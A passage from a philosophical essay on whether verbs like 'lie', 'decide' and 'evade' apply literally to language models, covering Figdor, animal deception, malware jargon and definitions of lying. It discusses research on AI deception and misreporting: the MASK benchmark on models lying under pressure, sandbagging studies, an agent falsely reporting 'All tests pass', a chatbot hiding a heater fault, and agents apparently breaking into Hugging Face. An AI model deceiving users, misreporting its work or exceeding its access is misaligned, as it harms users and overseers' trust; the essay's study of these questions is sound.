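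Both tests are harder to interpret when one of the subjects is a language model. "The witness and the chatbot both lied about the date" may not sound like a pun. Perhaps "lie" has begun to acquire a general sense that covers chatbots. Or perhaps the people who accept the sentence believe that the chatbot had the right date and meant to conceal it, in which case they are using "lie" in its usual sense. Unlike in the printer's case, asking "Really?" does not settle the matter, because some people will answer yes and others no.

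### Figdor's case for taking the verbs literally

Biologists say that fruit flies decide, that neurons prefer one stimulus to another and that plants communicate. In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), the philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that these statements are literal and that the verbs mean the same thing as when they are applied to people. She rejects the views that the statements are nonsense, that they are metaphors and that biologists have given the verbs a separate technical meaning. She points out that biologists write such sentences in sober reports of their results, with nothing to suggest a figure of speech.

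Her main argument draws on mathematical models that fit both people and other organisms. In the drift-diffusion model of decisions, evidence for two options accumulates, with random noise, until the running total reaches one of two boundaries, which determines the response. Strong evidence moves the total quickly towards the correct boundary. When the evidence is weak, noise has more influence, so responses are slower and more often wrong. Psychologists developed the model for people making quick choices, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving.

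In 2014 DasGupta and colleagues at Oxford tested fruit flies in a narrow chamber with a different concentration of an odour at each end. The flies took longer and made more mistakes when the two concentrations were closer together, and a model of the same kind described the results. Figdor treats this as evidence that "decide" refers to a single capacity that people and flies share. She thinks biologists have discovered that the verb applies more widely than people had assumed, much as chemists discovered that urea could be made in a laboratory.

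An obvious objection is that one equation can describe very different things. The mathematics of drift and diffusion also describes pollen grains moving in water, and nobody says that a grain decides when it reaches the edge of the dish. Figdor can reply that scientists use "decide" for flies but not for pollen. But that reply relies largely on how scientists talk, which is what she set out to explain.

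Another objection is that "decide" may apply to flies literally but only in its weakest sense. The cancellation tests showed that someone who decides to leave thereby intends to leave, but a fly that turns towards one end of a tube may have no real intention. If Figdor is right that flies literally decide, then either this entailment holds for human deciding but not for deciding in general, or the fly has a modest kind of intention. Neither answer is absurd, and the model of accumulating evidence is compatible with both.

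Figdor's cases are also living things. Giancotti points out that people are related to all other organisms but not to graphics processors. Figdor's conclusion could still be true of language models, but anyone who wants to extend her argument to them needs a mathematical model that fits both human decisions and the program's, and some reason to think the fit is more than a coincidence.

### Deception without intention

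Students of animal signals have chosen the option that Figdor rejects, a technical sense with an explicit definition. Searcy and Nowicki, in *The Evolution of Animal Communication* (2005), define deception by three conditions, which come to roughly this:

- A receiver picks up a signal from a signaller.
- The receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if the signal meant that something was the case.
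- That thing is not the case.

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* meet all of them. Males of other species flash as they fly, and females of their own species flash back. A *Photuris* female imitates that reply. The male approaches, which would be the right response if a mate were waiting, and she eats him. Biologists can establish this by recording the flashes and counting the males eaten, without knowing whether the firefly believes or intends anything.

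Searcy and Nowicki's definition of deception is looser than the ordinary meaning of "lie" but in one respect stricter than the ordinary meaning of "deceive". It requires the deceiver to gain something, so a mirage does not deceive travellers.

The definition is hard to apply to language models because it requires a benefit. For a firefly, the benefit is food and eventually offspring. A language model does not eat or reproduce, so a researcher who uses the definition must say what counts as a benefit instead. Gupta and colleagues' example definition uses reward. But a higher reward changes the program's internal numbers, and it is not obvious that this benefits the program as a meal benefits a firefly.

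Even in the study of animals, the word has a stronger use. Giancotti quotes a 1997 essay in which the primatologist Frans de Waal describes chimpanzees that appear to give false alarms to distract others from stolen food. De Waal suspects that they are trying to deceive, which is a claim about their aims, and he recommends turning the suspicion into predictions. One could check, for example, whether a chimpanzee gives the false alarm only when a rival is near enough to see the food. De Waal also warns against trusting first impressions, because a rhesus monkey that bares its teeth looks delighted to a human visitor, but people who have watched these monkeys for many hours know that it is frightened.

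Darwin had a similar problem with "natural selection", since nature makes no choices, unlike a farmer who selects rams for breeding. In *The Variation of Animals and Plants under Domestication*, which Giancotti quotes, he admitted that the term was "in some respects a bad one, as it seems to imply conscious choice". He expected readers to disregard that implication once they were used to the term. In a later edition of *On the Origin of Species*, he wrote that nobody objected when chemists spoke of the "elective affinities" of the elements.

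Darwin was right about biologists, who have used the term "natural selection" ever since without supposing that anybody does the selecting, but he was too hopeful about other readers. In 1866 Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at the theory independently, wrote to him that intelligent people kept taking the term to imply a chooser, and urged him to adopt Herbert Spencer's "survival of the fittest". Darwin began using that phrase alongside his own, but it misleads people too, because many of them take "fittest" to mean strongest.

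Biologists kept arguing about words for purpose. The term "teleonomy", coined to mean purposefulness without conscious intention, still has not caught on after half a century, according to Giancotti. He also quotes the biologist David Haig, whose lecturers warned him against language about purpose but called the heart a pump and RNA a messenger. These words presumably did not stop their students from learning how the heart works.

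### Sliding from one sense to the other

A technical sense does most harm when a writer defines it, shows that something meets the definition, and then draws a conclusion that follows only from the ordinary sense. The mistake is easy to see with fireflies:

- *Photuris* females deceive males of other species.
- Anyone who deceives another knows the truth.
- Therefore *Photuris* females know that they are not the mates the males are looking for.

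The first statement is true in the biologists' sense, and the second is plausible if "deceive" means deliberate deceit. No single meaning of the word makes both true, so the conclusion does not follow. The same reasoning looks much more natural when applied to a language model. A researcher defines deception as false output that increases reward, finds some, and concludes that the model has a hidden aim that will affect what it does in other situations. The model may well have such an aim, but output that meets this definition gives no reason to think so.

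In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), McDermott criticized naming a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" and called such names "wishful mnemonics". He accepted naming parts of a program by their purpose when programmers knew what the task was. A routine called SORT, for example, puts things in order, and anyone can check whether it has. But nobody in 1976 could say what a program had to do in order to understand, so programmers who used that name were claiming a success that nobody could test. He also criticized Conniver, a programming language of his own, for calling its multiple databases CONTEXTS, as if understanding a sentence in its context were easy. For one program he suggested the name NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER, which at least described the theory.

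In *Dreams of AI alignment*, Turner (2024) applies McDermott's warning to the vocabulary of AI safety research. His list of suspect words includes "reward", "agent", "optimal", "learning" and "training". Engineers use "reward" to mean a training score, but in everyday life a reward is something people want, so it is easy to conclude that a trained model wants a high score and will scheme to get one. Turner objects that this reverses cause and effect, since the reward shapes a program that probably won't pursue it.

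Finding out whether a given model pursues its score requires experiments and records, because calling the score a "reward" is not evidence that the model pursues it. METR and Redwood Research, for example, based their conclusion about the aims of the Hugging Face agents on what the agents had written and done.

Luciano Floridi and Anna Nobre describe the same kind of borrowing between whole fields in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds* (2024). AI researchers took words such as "learning" and "attention" from psychology, while brain researchers took "encoding", "storage" and "processing" from computing. In a language model, "attention" is a calculation that sets how much each earlier piece of text affects the next step. A reader who knows the word only from psychology may suppose that the program concentrates. Another may then argue from the comparison that human concentration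 is just such a calculation. The two fields then seem to confirm each other, although they have only exchanged words. Floridi and Nobre are still fairly optimistic that technical terms will lose their misleading associations as knowledge improves, more or less as Darwin expected.

One reader of Turner's essay doubted that the words were so much to blame. He said that by "expectation" he means a weighted average over a probability distribution, and that he does not want to add a disclaimer every time he uses the word. He proposed policing arguments rather than language, because replacing a word with its definition exposes any bad reasoning that relies on it. Turner replied that he had inferred confusion only after talking to people and finding mistakes in their reasoning that matched their words. He estimated that he had lost about 3,000 hours to such words, and he thought newcomers were especially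 vulnerable.

Replacing the verb with its definition, as the reader proposes, exposes the flaw in the firefly argument. Its second statement becomes "Anything that benefits when another animal responds to its false signal knows the truth", which nobody has a reason to believe. Cheung quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who explains an AI's wants by its outward behaviour, and the same substitution works for a definition like his. But it takes effort. Another reader of Turner's essay tries to keep track of both what a speaker probably means and what he himself would mean by the same words, and he reports that he basically can't do it when he is tired.

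## Does malware show that "evade" implies no mind?

Malware is software that somebody has written to do harm, for instance by stealing passwords. Security writers have long described it with verbs that also apply to people, and a defender of such verbs can build an argument on that habit:

1. Security writers say that malware evades, hides and spreads.
2. Their readers do not conclude that malware has a mind.
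3. Therefore these verbs do not by themselves imply that their subject has a mind.
4. Therefore they do not mislead when writers apply them to language models.

Step 3 is a claim about what words mean, while step 4 is a claim about what readers come to believe, so step 4 follows only if readers hold similar beliefs about malware and language models. "The cat went out at midnight" wouldn't alarm most people, but "The toddler went out at midnight" would. "Went out" means the same in both sentences, and people react differently because of what they know about cats and toddlers. Similarly, "evade" could mean the same thing for malware and for a language model, yet mislead readers only about the model.

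Step 3 doesn't quite follow from step 2 either. "Hate" entails feelings, but nobody concludes from "The printer hates me" that the printer has feelings, because nobody takes the sentence literally. So the defender also has to show that the verbs are literal when their subject is malware. The asteroid that evaded detection shows this for "evade", and fires and rumours show it for "spread". "Hide" is literal when a program hides a file, but it is doubtful that "The program hid from the scanner" is literal, because hiding oneself entails an intention.

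### Whose aim is it?

A critic may answer that malware does have an aim, which comes from its author's wish to get past the security software. This is derived intentionality, as with the valve whose purpose comes from its engineer. Dennett gives the example of a vending machine that accepts American quarters and is then shipped to Panama, where a local coin has the same size and weight. The internal state that used to register a quarter now registers the Panamanian coin. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but people now use it for something else. If malware is like this, readers accept "The malware evaded the scanner" because they think of the criminal behind it, so the sentence does imply a mind, though not one in the program.

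The best-known catalogue of attackers' methods fits the critic's account. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes ATT&CK, which sorts what attackers do by "tactics", meaning their reasons for doing it. All 15 definitions in its main list begin with "The adversary is trying to", and the adversary is a person or a group. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the organisation split the relevant tactic, "Defense Evasion", into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" in April 2026. The definition in MITRE's *Stealth* begins "The adversary is trying to hide and conceal their actions, appearing as normal behavior." A separate list for industrial control systems has kept the older word, and in MITRE's *Evasion* (2018) the adversary is also the one trying to avoid the defences. These definitions therefore don't show that experts say malware evades things, because their subject is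 the attacker.

The Malware Behavior Catalog is better evidence for step 1. It adapts ATT&CK's tactics for malware analysts and changes the grammatical subject from the adversary to the malware. ATT&CK's "The adversary is trying to steal account names and passwords" becomes "Malware aims to steal account names and passwords". The catalog also includes "Malware aims to evade detection".

Derived intentionality explains "aims" well in these sentences. Aiming to do something means intending it, so "aims" is a much stronger verb than "evade", and analysts presumably read it as shorthand for what the malware's author wanted. But "evade" can be true without an author's aim. Programmers say, and literally mean, that a bug evaded three rounds of testing, even though the programmer who made the mistake wanted the tests to find it.

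The critic's point is a stronger objection to step 4. Readers who look for someone with an aim when malware evades a scanner soon find a criminal, but there may be no such person when a language model evades a check. For example, nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to break into Hugging Face. Readers who expect an aim behind every evasion may then attribute that aim to the model because they can't think of anyone else.

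IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception* considers a similar choice for the word "deception". It links intent to having a theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others intend and want. If deception requires that ability, one could say that current AI deceives only as the tool of a person who means to deceive. The article also allows that AI agents can learn deceptive behaviour without understanding what deception is. Malware is a good model for AI deception on the first account, where the person who means to deceive corresponds to the malware author, but on the second there may be no such person.

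### Viruses that nobody wrote

Biological viruses "evade" the immune system, but they have no brain to plan with and, unlike malware, no author. Copying errors produce variants of a virus, and the variants that the immune system happens to miss leave more copies. If "evade" is literal here, something can evade without having a mind or being designed by one.

Some people deny that this use of "evade" is literal. A writer for Reasons to Believe, a Christian apologetics organisation, used to tell students at the University of Virginia that such talk was imprecise and unscientific. The writer argues that viruses do not choose, plan or scheme, and "do not evade attack" either, but admits that scientific publications are full of such language. The writer is right about planning and scheming, which require an aim, but something can evade attack without having one.

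A philosopher might object that natural selection gives the virus an aim, much as a programmer gives one to malware. Dennett would be sympathetic, since he thinks that human aims derive from natural selection too. The virus's aim could then still be called "derived", but the critic's argument depends on there being a person behind the virus, and natural selection isn't a person and has nothing in mind.

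The comparison with viruses supports step 3, then. It is less helpful for step 4, because some people may take language about viruses more literally than scientists intend. Keith Taber, who writes about science teaching, discusses the statement that viruses may try to hide from the immune system in Science-Education-Research's *Other microbes are not accepting defeat*. He thinks such language can make an unfamiliar process easier to follow, but warns that listeners may not recognise it as metaphorical. (His example has "try to" in it, which is stronger than "evade".)

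*Scientific and Folk Theories of Viral Transmission*, a 2022 study of how people explain COVID-19 and colds, shows how common this kind of language is. Most participants used it somewhere in their answers, mainly for processes they couldn't see. It appeared in 28% of explanations of why a virus is or isn't alive and 26% of explanations of how a vaccine works, but in only 0 to 2% of explanations of visible matters, such as how people catch the disease or why washing hands helps. However, the researchers counted any answer that treated viruses or bodily processes as acting, intending, thinking or being alive, so an answer saying that the body "fights" an infection could count even if the writer didn't believe that a virus or a white blood cell has thoughts.

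Roberts, Handley and Polito (2024), in *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*, studied beliefs instead of phrasing. People who scored higher for anthropomorphism, or for seeing purposes in things, felt less uncertain and less threatened by the coronavirus, and reported changing their behaviour more. Roberts and colleagues suggest that these people may see the virus as something that acts and pursues goals. If so, step 2 would be doubtful for biological viruses, at least for some readers. But these findings are correlations, so they can't show that verbs caused anyone to hold the belief.

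Students' answers about evolution are also hard to interpret. *yEvo*, a report on a laboratory course in which school students study evolution in yeast, includes a question about whether individual microbes develop mutations "in order to become resistant to an antibiotic and survive". Only 12 of 41 students disagreed before the course, and 19 afterwards. Those who agreed were more likely to describe the mutation as serving a purpose. They were wrong about evolution, but they needn't have believed that microbes have minds, since we also say that a valve opens in order to release pressure. *Darwin's tales*, a study of children's books on evolution, describes how people come to think that organisms consciously decide to evolve, which is a mistake about minds. It connects this idea with anthropomorphic thinking in general, so the word "evade" may have little to do with it.

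### What readers already know about software

Most people who read about malware know that it is code that does nothing until a computer runs it. Many are less sure about language models. *LLMorphism* (2026), a paper on people who come to see themselves as language models, cites several studies in which users attributed mental states to the models, including the capacity for experience. The word "evaded" could therefore strengthen a reader's suspicion that a language model has a mind without changing their opinion of malware. This objection is compatible with step 3 but removes the shared background that step 4 needs.

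A defender can point out that programmers have long talked about software as if it were alive, without obvious harm. They "kill" a process (a running program), put computers to sleep, and speak of parent and child processes. *Anthropomorphization*, an entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, includes "The protocol handler got confused" and a description of two circuit cards that "fight over interrupt 9".

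"Kill a process" proves less than it seems to. A person does the killing, so the phrase doesn't say that the software does anything, and "kill" has a specialised sense here, to make a program stop. Idioms with software as the subject are closer to "the model decided". An operating system decides which program runs next, and a server refuses a connection. In its ordinary sense "refuse" entails an intention, but a programmer who sees "Connection refused" suspects that no program was listening at the other end. ("Listening" is another of these idioms.)

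Many such words began as metaphors that speakers no longer notice. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026), a paper on the design of chatbots, quotes the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn as saying that a metaphor can die when people forget it is one and take it literally. That is harmless if the word has acquired a new meaning. In Science-Education-Research's *So who's not a clever little virus then?*, Taber gives the example of "charge", which gunners used for loading a cannon before physicists borrowed it. The electrical sense no longer suggests gunpowder. But readers of "the model lied" might forget the metaphor and keep the old meaning, and so believe that the model intended something.

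According to the Jargon File, programmers who use these idioms tend to regard people as machines too, so they find "The program wants to go into an infinite loop" no stranger than a person wanting chocolate. Such a programmer may well think that "want" implies a mind, and that a machine could have one. The idioms therefore don't show that programmers think the verbs have nothing to do with minds.

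Another explanation in the same entry is close to derived intentionality. A programmer who says that the code "got confused" may mean that he was confused when he wrote it, and that the code merely carried his confusion into the computer. A third explanation is that such talk is a form of humility, because simple rules can produce behaviour that even the people who wrote them don't fully understand. The Jargon File accepts all three explanations, but they are folklore, not survey findings.

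These idioms also developed among experts. Dijkstra objected strongly to anthropomorphic talk about computers. Wheeler (2013) points out on his blog that it is widespread even among people who understand the machines, and he sees no evidence that it is going away. That is a fair defence of experts who talk this way, but it doesn't help newspaper readers, who may never have written a program and have only the word "decided" to go by.

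Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* describes research in which people responded to computers with the social cues they use with one another, even though they knew they were dealing with software. Knowledge may therefore not protect people completely from being misled, but this research doesn't show that the idioms misled anyone, because someone can say "please" to a computer without believing it has a mind.

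### Security writers rarely say that malware lies

Security writers seem to use "evade" freely for malware but "lie" and "decide" only rarely. TechRadar's *This new malware has developed a spooky way*, about a malicious file that contained a message for AI-based scanners, puts quotation marks around "talk" and "tell" but not around "avoid detection" or "evasion". It apparently treats the talking as figurative and the avoiding as literal. One article can't establish a general habit, and confirming it would require counting the verbs in a large collection of security reports.

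If the habit is real, the argument from malware covers only "evade", not "lie" or "decide". If readers hardly ever see "lie" in sentences about malware, they can't have shown that it is harmless there. *Smuggling in a "Self"*, an essay on how people describe AI, lists "wants, knows, tries, refuses, understands, lies, decides" as verbs for persons, and argues that applying them to a language model asserts that it has a self. "Evade" isn't on the list. The essay also claims that everyday English has no way to call something smart without implying that it is conscious. Even if that's true, a writer can report that a model evaded a check without calling the model smart.

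The defender could reply that writers rarely say malware "lies" because everyone can see who the liar is. Some malicious programs display a false warning that the computer is infected, so that the victim will pay for a useless cure. People already call the warning fake and the sellers crooks, so calling the program a liar would add nothing. That may explain why writers don't need the verb for malware, but it doesn't show that the verb wouldn't mislead readers if writers used it. With language models, it is also much less obvious who the liar is.

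### Models say "I"

A chatbot can write "I decided to skip the tests", so a journalist who reports that it decided to skip them may only be repeating its wording. Malware normally produces no such sentences. Freire and colleagues list first-person self-reference among the human-like features that designers deliberately give AI systems, along with names, voices and emotional language. They call the tendency to perceive a mind behind fluent text "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in random patterns. *LLMorphism* offers a plausible explanation. Until recently, almost only people produced open-ended, meaningful language, so inferring a mind from it was a good rule of thumb.

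The word "I" is not enough on its own to make people think a program has a mind, however. In 1971 Creeper, a harmless experimental program often called the first computer virus, moved between computers on an early network and displayed "I'm the creeper: catch me if you can". Anybody who saw the message could guess that a programmer had written it as a joke. Similarly, victims of ransomware take the "we" in a ransom note to mean the criminals.

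When a language model's output contains "I", usually no person wrote the sentence. The model generates it in response to what the user has just typed, and will generate more sentences with "I" if the user asks why. Readers therefore can't attribute the words to an author as easily as they can with Creeper. Attributing them to a mind in the model may still be a mistake, but it is a much easier one to make. This counts against step 4 even for "evade", because someone who has chatted with a model may bring that experience to a news report that never uses the word "I".

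### An experiment on malware and language models

No published experiment seems to have measured what readers infer from sentences about malware, so step 2 is an assumption, even though it sounds like the safest part of the argument. Researchers have tested the wording of descriptions of AI products. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), for example, tested whether human-like wording made people trust a product more. Trust is a poor measure for malware, because nobody wants malware on their computer, but the study's definition of human-like wording is more helpful. An active verb counts only if it suggests some intention or independence, since machines can actively process things without anybody crediting them with human abilities. "Deciding" counts under this definition, and an experiment on malware could test whether "evading" should too.

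In a suitable experiment, every participant would read a short report of the same event, in which a security check failed to flag a program. Researchers would vary four things at random:

- The program is either malware or an AI agent.
- The report says that the program "evaded the check", that it "tried to evade the check" or that "the check did not detect the program".
- Half of the reports mention who made the program and what they wanted it to do, and the other half leave this out.
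- Half of the reports quote a message from the program that contains the word "I".

Participants would then answer whether the program had an aim, whether it knew about the check and whether it could feel anything. A week earlier, they would have answered general questions about what software can do, so the researchers could separate the effect of the verb from participants' existing opinions.

If readers were no more likely to attribute an aim or knowledge to either program after reading "evaded" than after reading "did not detect", that would support step 4. If "evaded" made them more likely to do so only for the AI agent, step 4 would be false, but step 3 could still be true, because the difference would come from what readers believe about AI. If it made them more likely to do so for malware as well, that would count against step 2. "Tried to evade" is a useful comparison, since it should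 lead readers to attribute an aim even if "evaded" doesn't.

The experiment would need many participants, because finding out whether a verb affects readers differently for malware and for AI agents takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size across both. The researchers would also have to ask participants whose aim they mean, since somebody who says that the malware wanted the passwords may only mean that its author did.

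## What would make it true that a language model lied?

Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a traditional one with four conditions:

- The speaker makes a statement, in words or other conventional signs.
- The speaker believes the statement to be false.
- The speaker addresses it to another person.
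- The speaker intends that person to believe it.

On the traditional definition, a lie doesn't have to be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be there, but the prisoner has still lied. People can also mislead with true statements. When John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, she truthfully replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but she went out with him the night before. Mary has misled John without lying. So checking a language model's output against the facts isn't enough to establish whether it lied.

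A critic might say that a model fails even the first condition, making a statement. On a widely accepted definition, someone makes a statement by uttering words and intending the hearer to recognise that they are meant in a standard sense. If models have no intentions, they make no statements. On a looser view, a sentence is a statement if it presents something as fact, and chatbots produce many such sentences. The remaining dispute on that view is about belief and intention.

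### Lying without an intention to deceive

Many philosophers now think a liar needn't intend to deceive anyone. Thomas Carson gives the example of a student who has cheated on an exam and denies it to the dean. The student knows the dean won't believe him, but he also knows the dean never punishes anyone who hasn't confessed. Carson thinks the student lies, even though he doesn't intend to deceive the dean.

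Carson's definition of lying requires a guarantee of truth instead of an intention to deceive. For him, people lie if they make a false statement that they don't believe, in a context where making it amounts to promising that it is true. They aren't lying if they think they are making no such promise. Novelists and actors don't promise that what they say is true. Other philosophers require an assertion instead of a guarantee, but they disagree about what an assertion is.

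It is unclear whether a chatbot's answer comes with a guarantee. Many chatbots display a notice that their answers may contain mistakes. If the notice cancels the guarantee, those chatbots cannot lie in Carson's sense. But a shopkeeper who puts up a sign saying "We sometimes make mistakes" can still lie to a customer, so the notice probably doesn't rule out a guarantee.

Carson also allows a weaker belief condition, which requires only that speakers don't believe what they say. Someone who says flatly that a train is running, with no idea whether it is, would then be lying. Carson wrote his definition for persons. Without that restriction, it would be far too easy to satisfy, since a broken digital thermometer has no beliefs and so doesn't believe the temperature it displays.

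### An invented citation

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a source, and it gives the author, title and journal of an article that doesn't exist. The chatbot presents the article as real, so it has made a statement in the looser sense. But there is usually no sign that it meets the belief condition. A model can generate a plausible reference piece by piece, as it does any other text, without anything in it representing the article as nonexistent. In that case, the answer is false but isn't a lie on the traditional definition.

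*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggests generating a model's answer to the same question many times. The answers will vary widely if the model is making things up, but will stay much the same if it has learned something false. For example, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may name France as the champions every time, which resembles an honest mistake.

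They also describe a game in which a chatbot has to "think of" an object while the user asks yes-or-no questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits, so it had not settled on an object at the start. Likewise, if the citation changes every time the user regenerates the reply, the model probably had no particular article in mind.

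Neither pattern shows that the chatbot lied to the student. Researchers would need evidence that the model had the information that the article didn't exist. They could ask it about the article in fresh conversations, mixing in questions about real but obscure articles in case it answers "no" every time. If it reliably told the real articles from the invented one, it would be plausible that the model met the belief condition. A chain of thought that included "I don't know of a source, so I'll make one up" would be more direct evidence of this, and also some evidence of an intention to deceive. The model might meet Carson's weaker condition if it registered its uncertainty and gave the citation without qualification.

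Hicks, Humphries and Slater, in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, reject both "lying" and "hallucinating" as names for a language model's false output. They prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, because the programs can't be concerned with truth and their designers built them to produce text that seems concerned with it. Frankfurt writes, in a passage quoted in Language Log's post *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that a liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs about them. A bullshitter may do neither, but he always tries to deceive people about what he is up to.

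The word "attempts" is a problem because, like "tries", it entails an intention. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept does not fit a system that isn't an agent in the philosophical sense. Hicks and colleagues can answer that they also recognise a "soft" kind of bullshit, which requires indifference to truth but no intention to mislead. This makes the label easier to defend, but also a weaker accusation than Frankfurt's.

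Indifference to truth can mean not caring about the truth or producing output that doesn't depend on it. A working thermometer is indifferent only in the first sense, because its reading depends on the temperature. A language model may also care about nothing and still give answers that depend on accurate information. "Bullshit" suits a citation that varies at random, but it is less suitable when the model has the right answer and gives a different one because of its instructions.

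### A false answer given on instructions

Suppose a company uses hidden instructions to tell its customer service chatbot that a heater has a dangerous fault and that the chatbot must tell customers there are no known faults. A customer asks, and the chatbot answers that there are none.

The evidence for the belief condition is much better here, because the fact is in the text from which the model generated its answer. To check whether the model can use that fact, researchers can delete the order to conceal the fault and ask the customer's question again. If the chatbot then reports the fault, it had the information and the order changed its answer.

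Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, developed a large-scale version of this comparison. Many earlier tests of "honesty" had in fact measured accuracy, so a model could score better simply by knowing more. MASK measures the two separately:

1. The model gets a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement.
2. In separate conversations, the researchers ask it about the same fact three times without any pressure. For yes-or-no matters they add two indirect questions.
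3. Another language model works out what each answer claims, and a program compares the claims.

An answer given under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's consistent answer to the neutral questions. Evasive answers don't count, and neither do cases where the model has no consistent view. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that the researchers skip the neutral questions when the prompt supplies the facts, as in the heater example.

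Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 examples. Among the ten models whose rates they list, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Developers have since released several generations of models, so these percentages from early 2025 don't describe the ones people use now.

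The researchers checked the scoring against 150 examples they labelled by hand, and the two agreed in 86.4% of cases. They also followed up GPT-4o's answers with a question designed to remove the pressure. Its replies matched the benchmark's label of lying or honesty 83.6% of the time, which they take as evidence that the benchmark identifies lies. But the follow-up and the neutral questions both ask the model about a fact without pressure, so one would expect the answers to agree. The follow-up is a useful check on the belief condition, but the model's replies are not admissions that it lied.

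MASK also doesn't test whether the model intends to deceive. Ren and colleagues include that intention in their definition of lying, but they say they built it into the scenarios instead of checking for it in each answer. In some scenarios, the model writes false text that a user could pass on to others. A speechwriter who drafts a false speech for a politician has helped him lie, but she hasn't deceived the politician, who knows it is false. Some of the "lies" in MASK may therefore be closer to ghostwriting.

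In the heater example, the obvious explanation for the false answer is that the company told the model to give it. Summerfield and colleagues make this point about experiments on "sandbagging", in which researchers instructed models to answer certain questions wrongly and the models did. They argue that the results are compatible with the much less worrying hypothesis that models tend to follow instructions.

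People can lie on instructions, though. A shop assistant who, on her manager's orders, tells customers that the heater has no faults is lying to them, because she means them to believe it. She has that aim even though it came from an order. The question about the chatbot is whether it has anything corresponding to her aim or merely reproduces a sentence.

One way to investigate this is to vary what the customer knows. If she writes that she has the recall notice in front of her, the chatbot may repeat that there are no known faults, or it may change its story, perhaps by claiming that the notice concerns an older model. Changing the story to fit what she could still believe would be evidence of an aim, especially if the chatbot did so with many customers.

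Shanahan and colleagues describe a similar test with a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. A chatbot playing the dealer would be expected to deceive the first buyer about the age and the second about the mileage. Someone who plays both buyers in separate conversations can expose the deception.

It is more reasonable to call the company a liar than the chatbot. On the traditional definition, people can lie to one another through things that aren't people, for instance by entering false answers at a cash machine. The company knew about the fault and wanted customers to believe there was none. Even if the company lied, the chatbot may have lied too, just as a shop assistant can share a manager's guilt.

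### A report that the tests passed

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to repair a program. The agent changes the code, runs the tests and reports "All tests pass", but its log shows that three failed.

The log proves that the report is false, but not that the model believed it to be false. The model may have missed the failures in a log thousands of lines long, or the surrounding software may have cut them off. The model may also have produced the text that usually follows a successful repair, without using the test results.

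Summerfield and colleagues write that a deceiver must mislead someone with false information while privately maintaining an accurate representation of how things are. Where experiments can't establish both, they recommend "due caution" with mentalistic terms, but not a ban. In one of their examples, researchers asked a model to write positive comments about a company's electric vehicles. When the model later had to report any unethical requests to an auditor, it didn't mention this one, and the researchers called that spontaneous deception. But the model may not have classified the request as unethical. Even if it had, it only omitted the request from its report, and on the traditional definition an omission isn't a lie.

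With the AI agent, researchers can return to the moment before the report and continue the run in several ways:

- They can ask how many tests failed. If the model answers "three", the information was available to it.
- They can change the log so that all the tests passed. If the model writes the same report whatever the log contains, the report doesn't depend on the results, and "bullshit" describes it better than "lie".
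- They can add that failures are acceptable as long as the report lists them. If the model then reports the failures, the pressure to succeed probably contributed to the false report.

Researchers can also examine the model's internal numbers. One method is to record these numbers while the model processes sentences known to be true or false, and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. Researchers then apply the classifier while the model writes "All tests pass". If it classifies the sentence as false, that is evidence for the belief condition that doesn't depend on asking the model anything. However, the classifier may have learned to detect something else that often goes with truth, such as how familiar a sentence is, so researchers have to test it on unusual true sentences, familiar errors and sentences with "not" in them.

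There is some independent evidence that models contain usable information of this kind. Ren and colleagues cite a model that was trained on Othello moves and represents the board internally, and Llama 2 models that have structured representations of places and times. They think these findings support speaking of beliefs "in a meaningful sense", but accept that this is still disputed.

They also tried to make models more honest by changing their internal activity. They recorded the activity of two Llama 2 models under instructions to be honest and under instructions to be dishonest, calculated the difference, and trained the models to shift their activity in the honest direction. Honesty scores rose by 6.6% for the smaller model and 13.1% for the larger. Adding an instruction to be honest raised them by 12.2% and 8.8% respectively. The experiment shows that researchers can alter something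 inside a model that affects how often it contradicts itself under pressure. But the difference came from instructions, so it may represent "behave honestly" rather than "this sentence is true".

None of this shows what the false report was for. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues have proposed a definition of deception that covers intention as well, and that refers only to behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it roughly as follows:

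- A system believes something if it acts as though it had observed that it was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it was false.
- A system intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for behaving as it does. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, it would be willing to behave in another way.
- One system deceives another if it intentionally influences the other's decision, the other has a false belief, and the deceiver doesn't share that belief.

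They illustrate this with a game. A defender is strong with 90% probability and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. It can stand its ground or retreat, and then an attacker decides whether to attack. The attacker wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender gets two points for not being attacked, plus one point for standing its ground if strong or retreating if weak.

The attacker's best policy is to attack only if the defender retreats. A weak defender therefore gets one point for retreating and two for standing its ground, so it bluffs. To test whether it intends to prevent the attack, suppose that the attacker will never attack. Then the weak defender gets three points for retreating and two for standing its ground, so it stops bluffing. Preventing the attack was its reason for bluffing, so under the definition it intended to prevent the attack.

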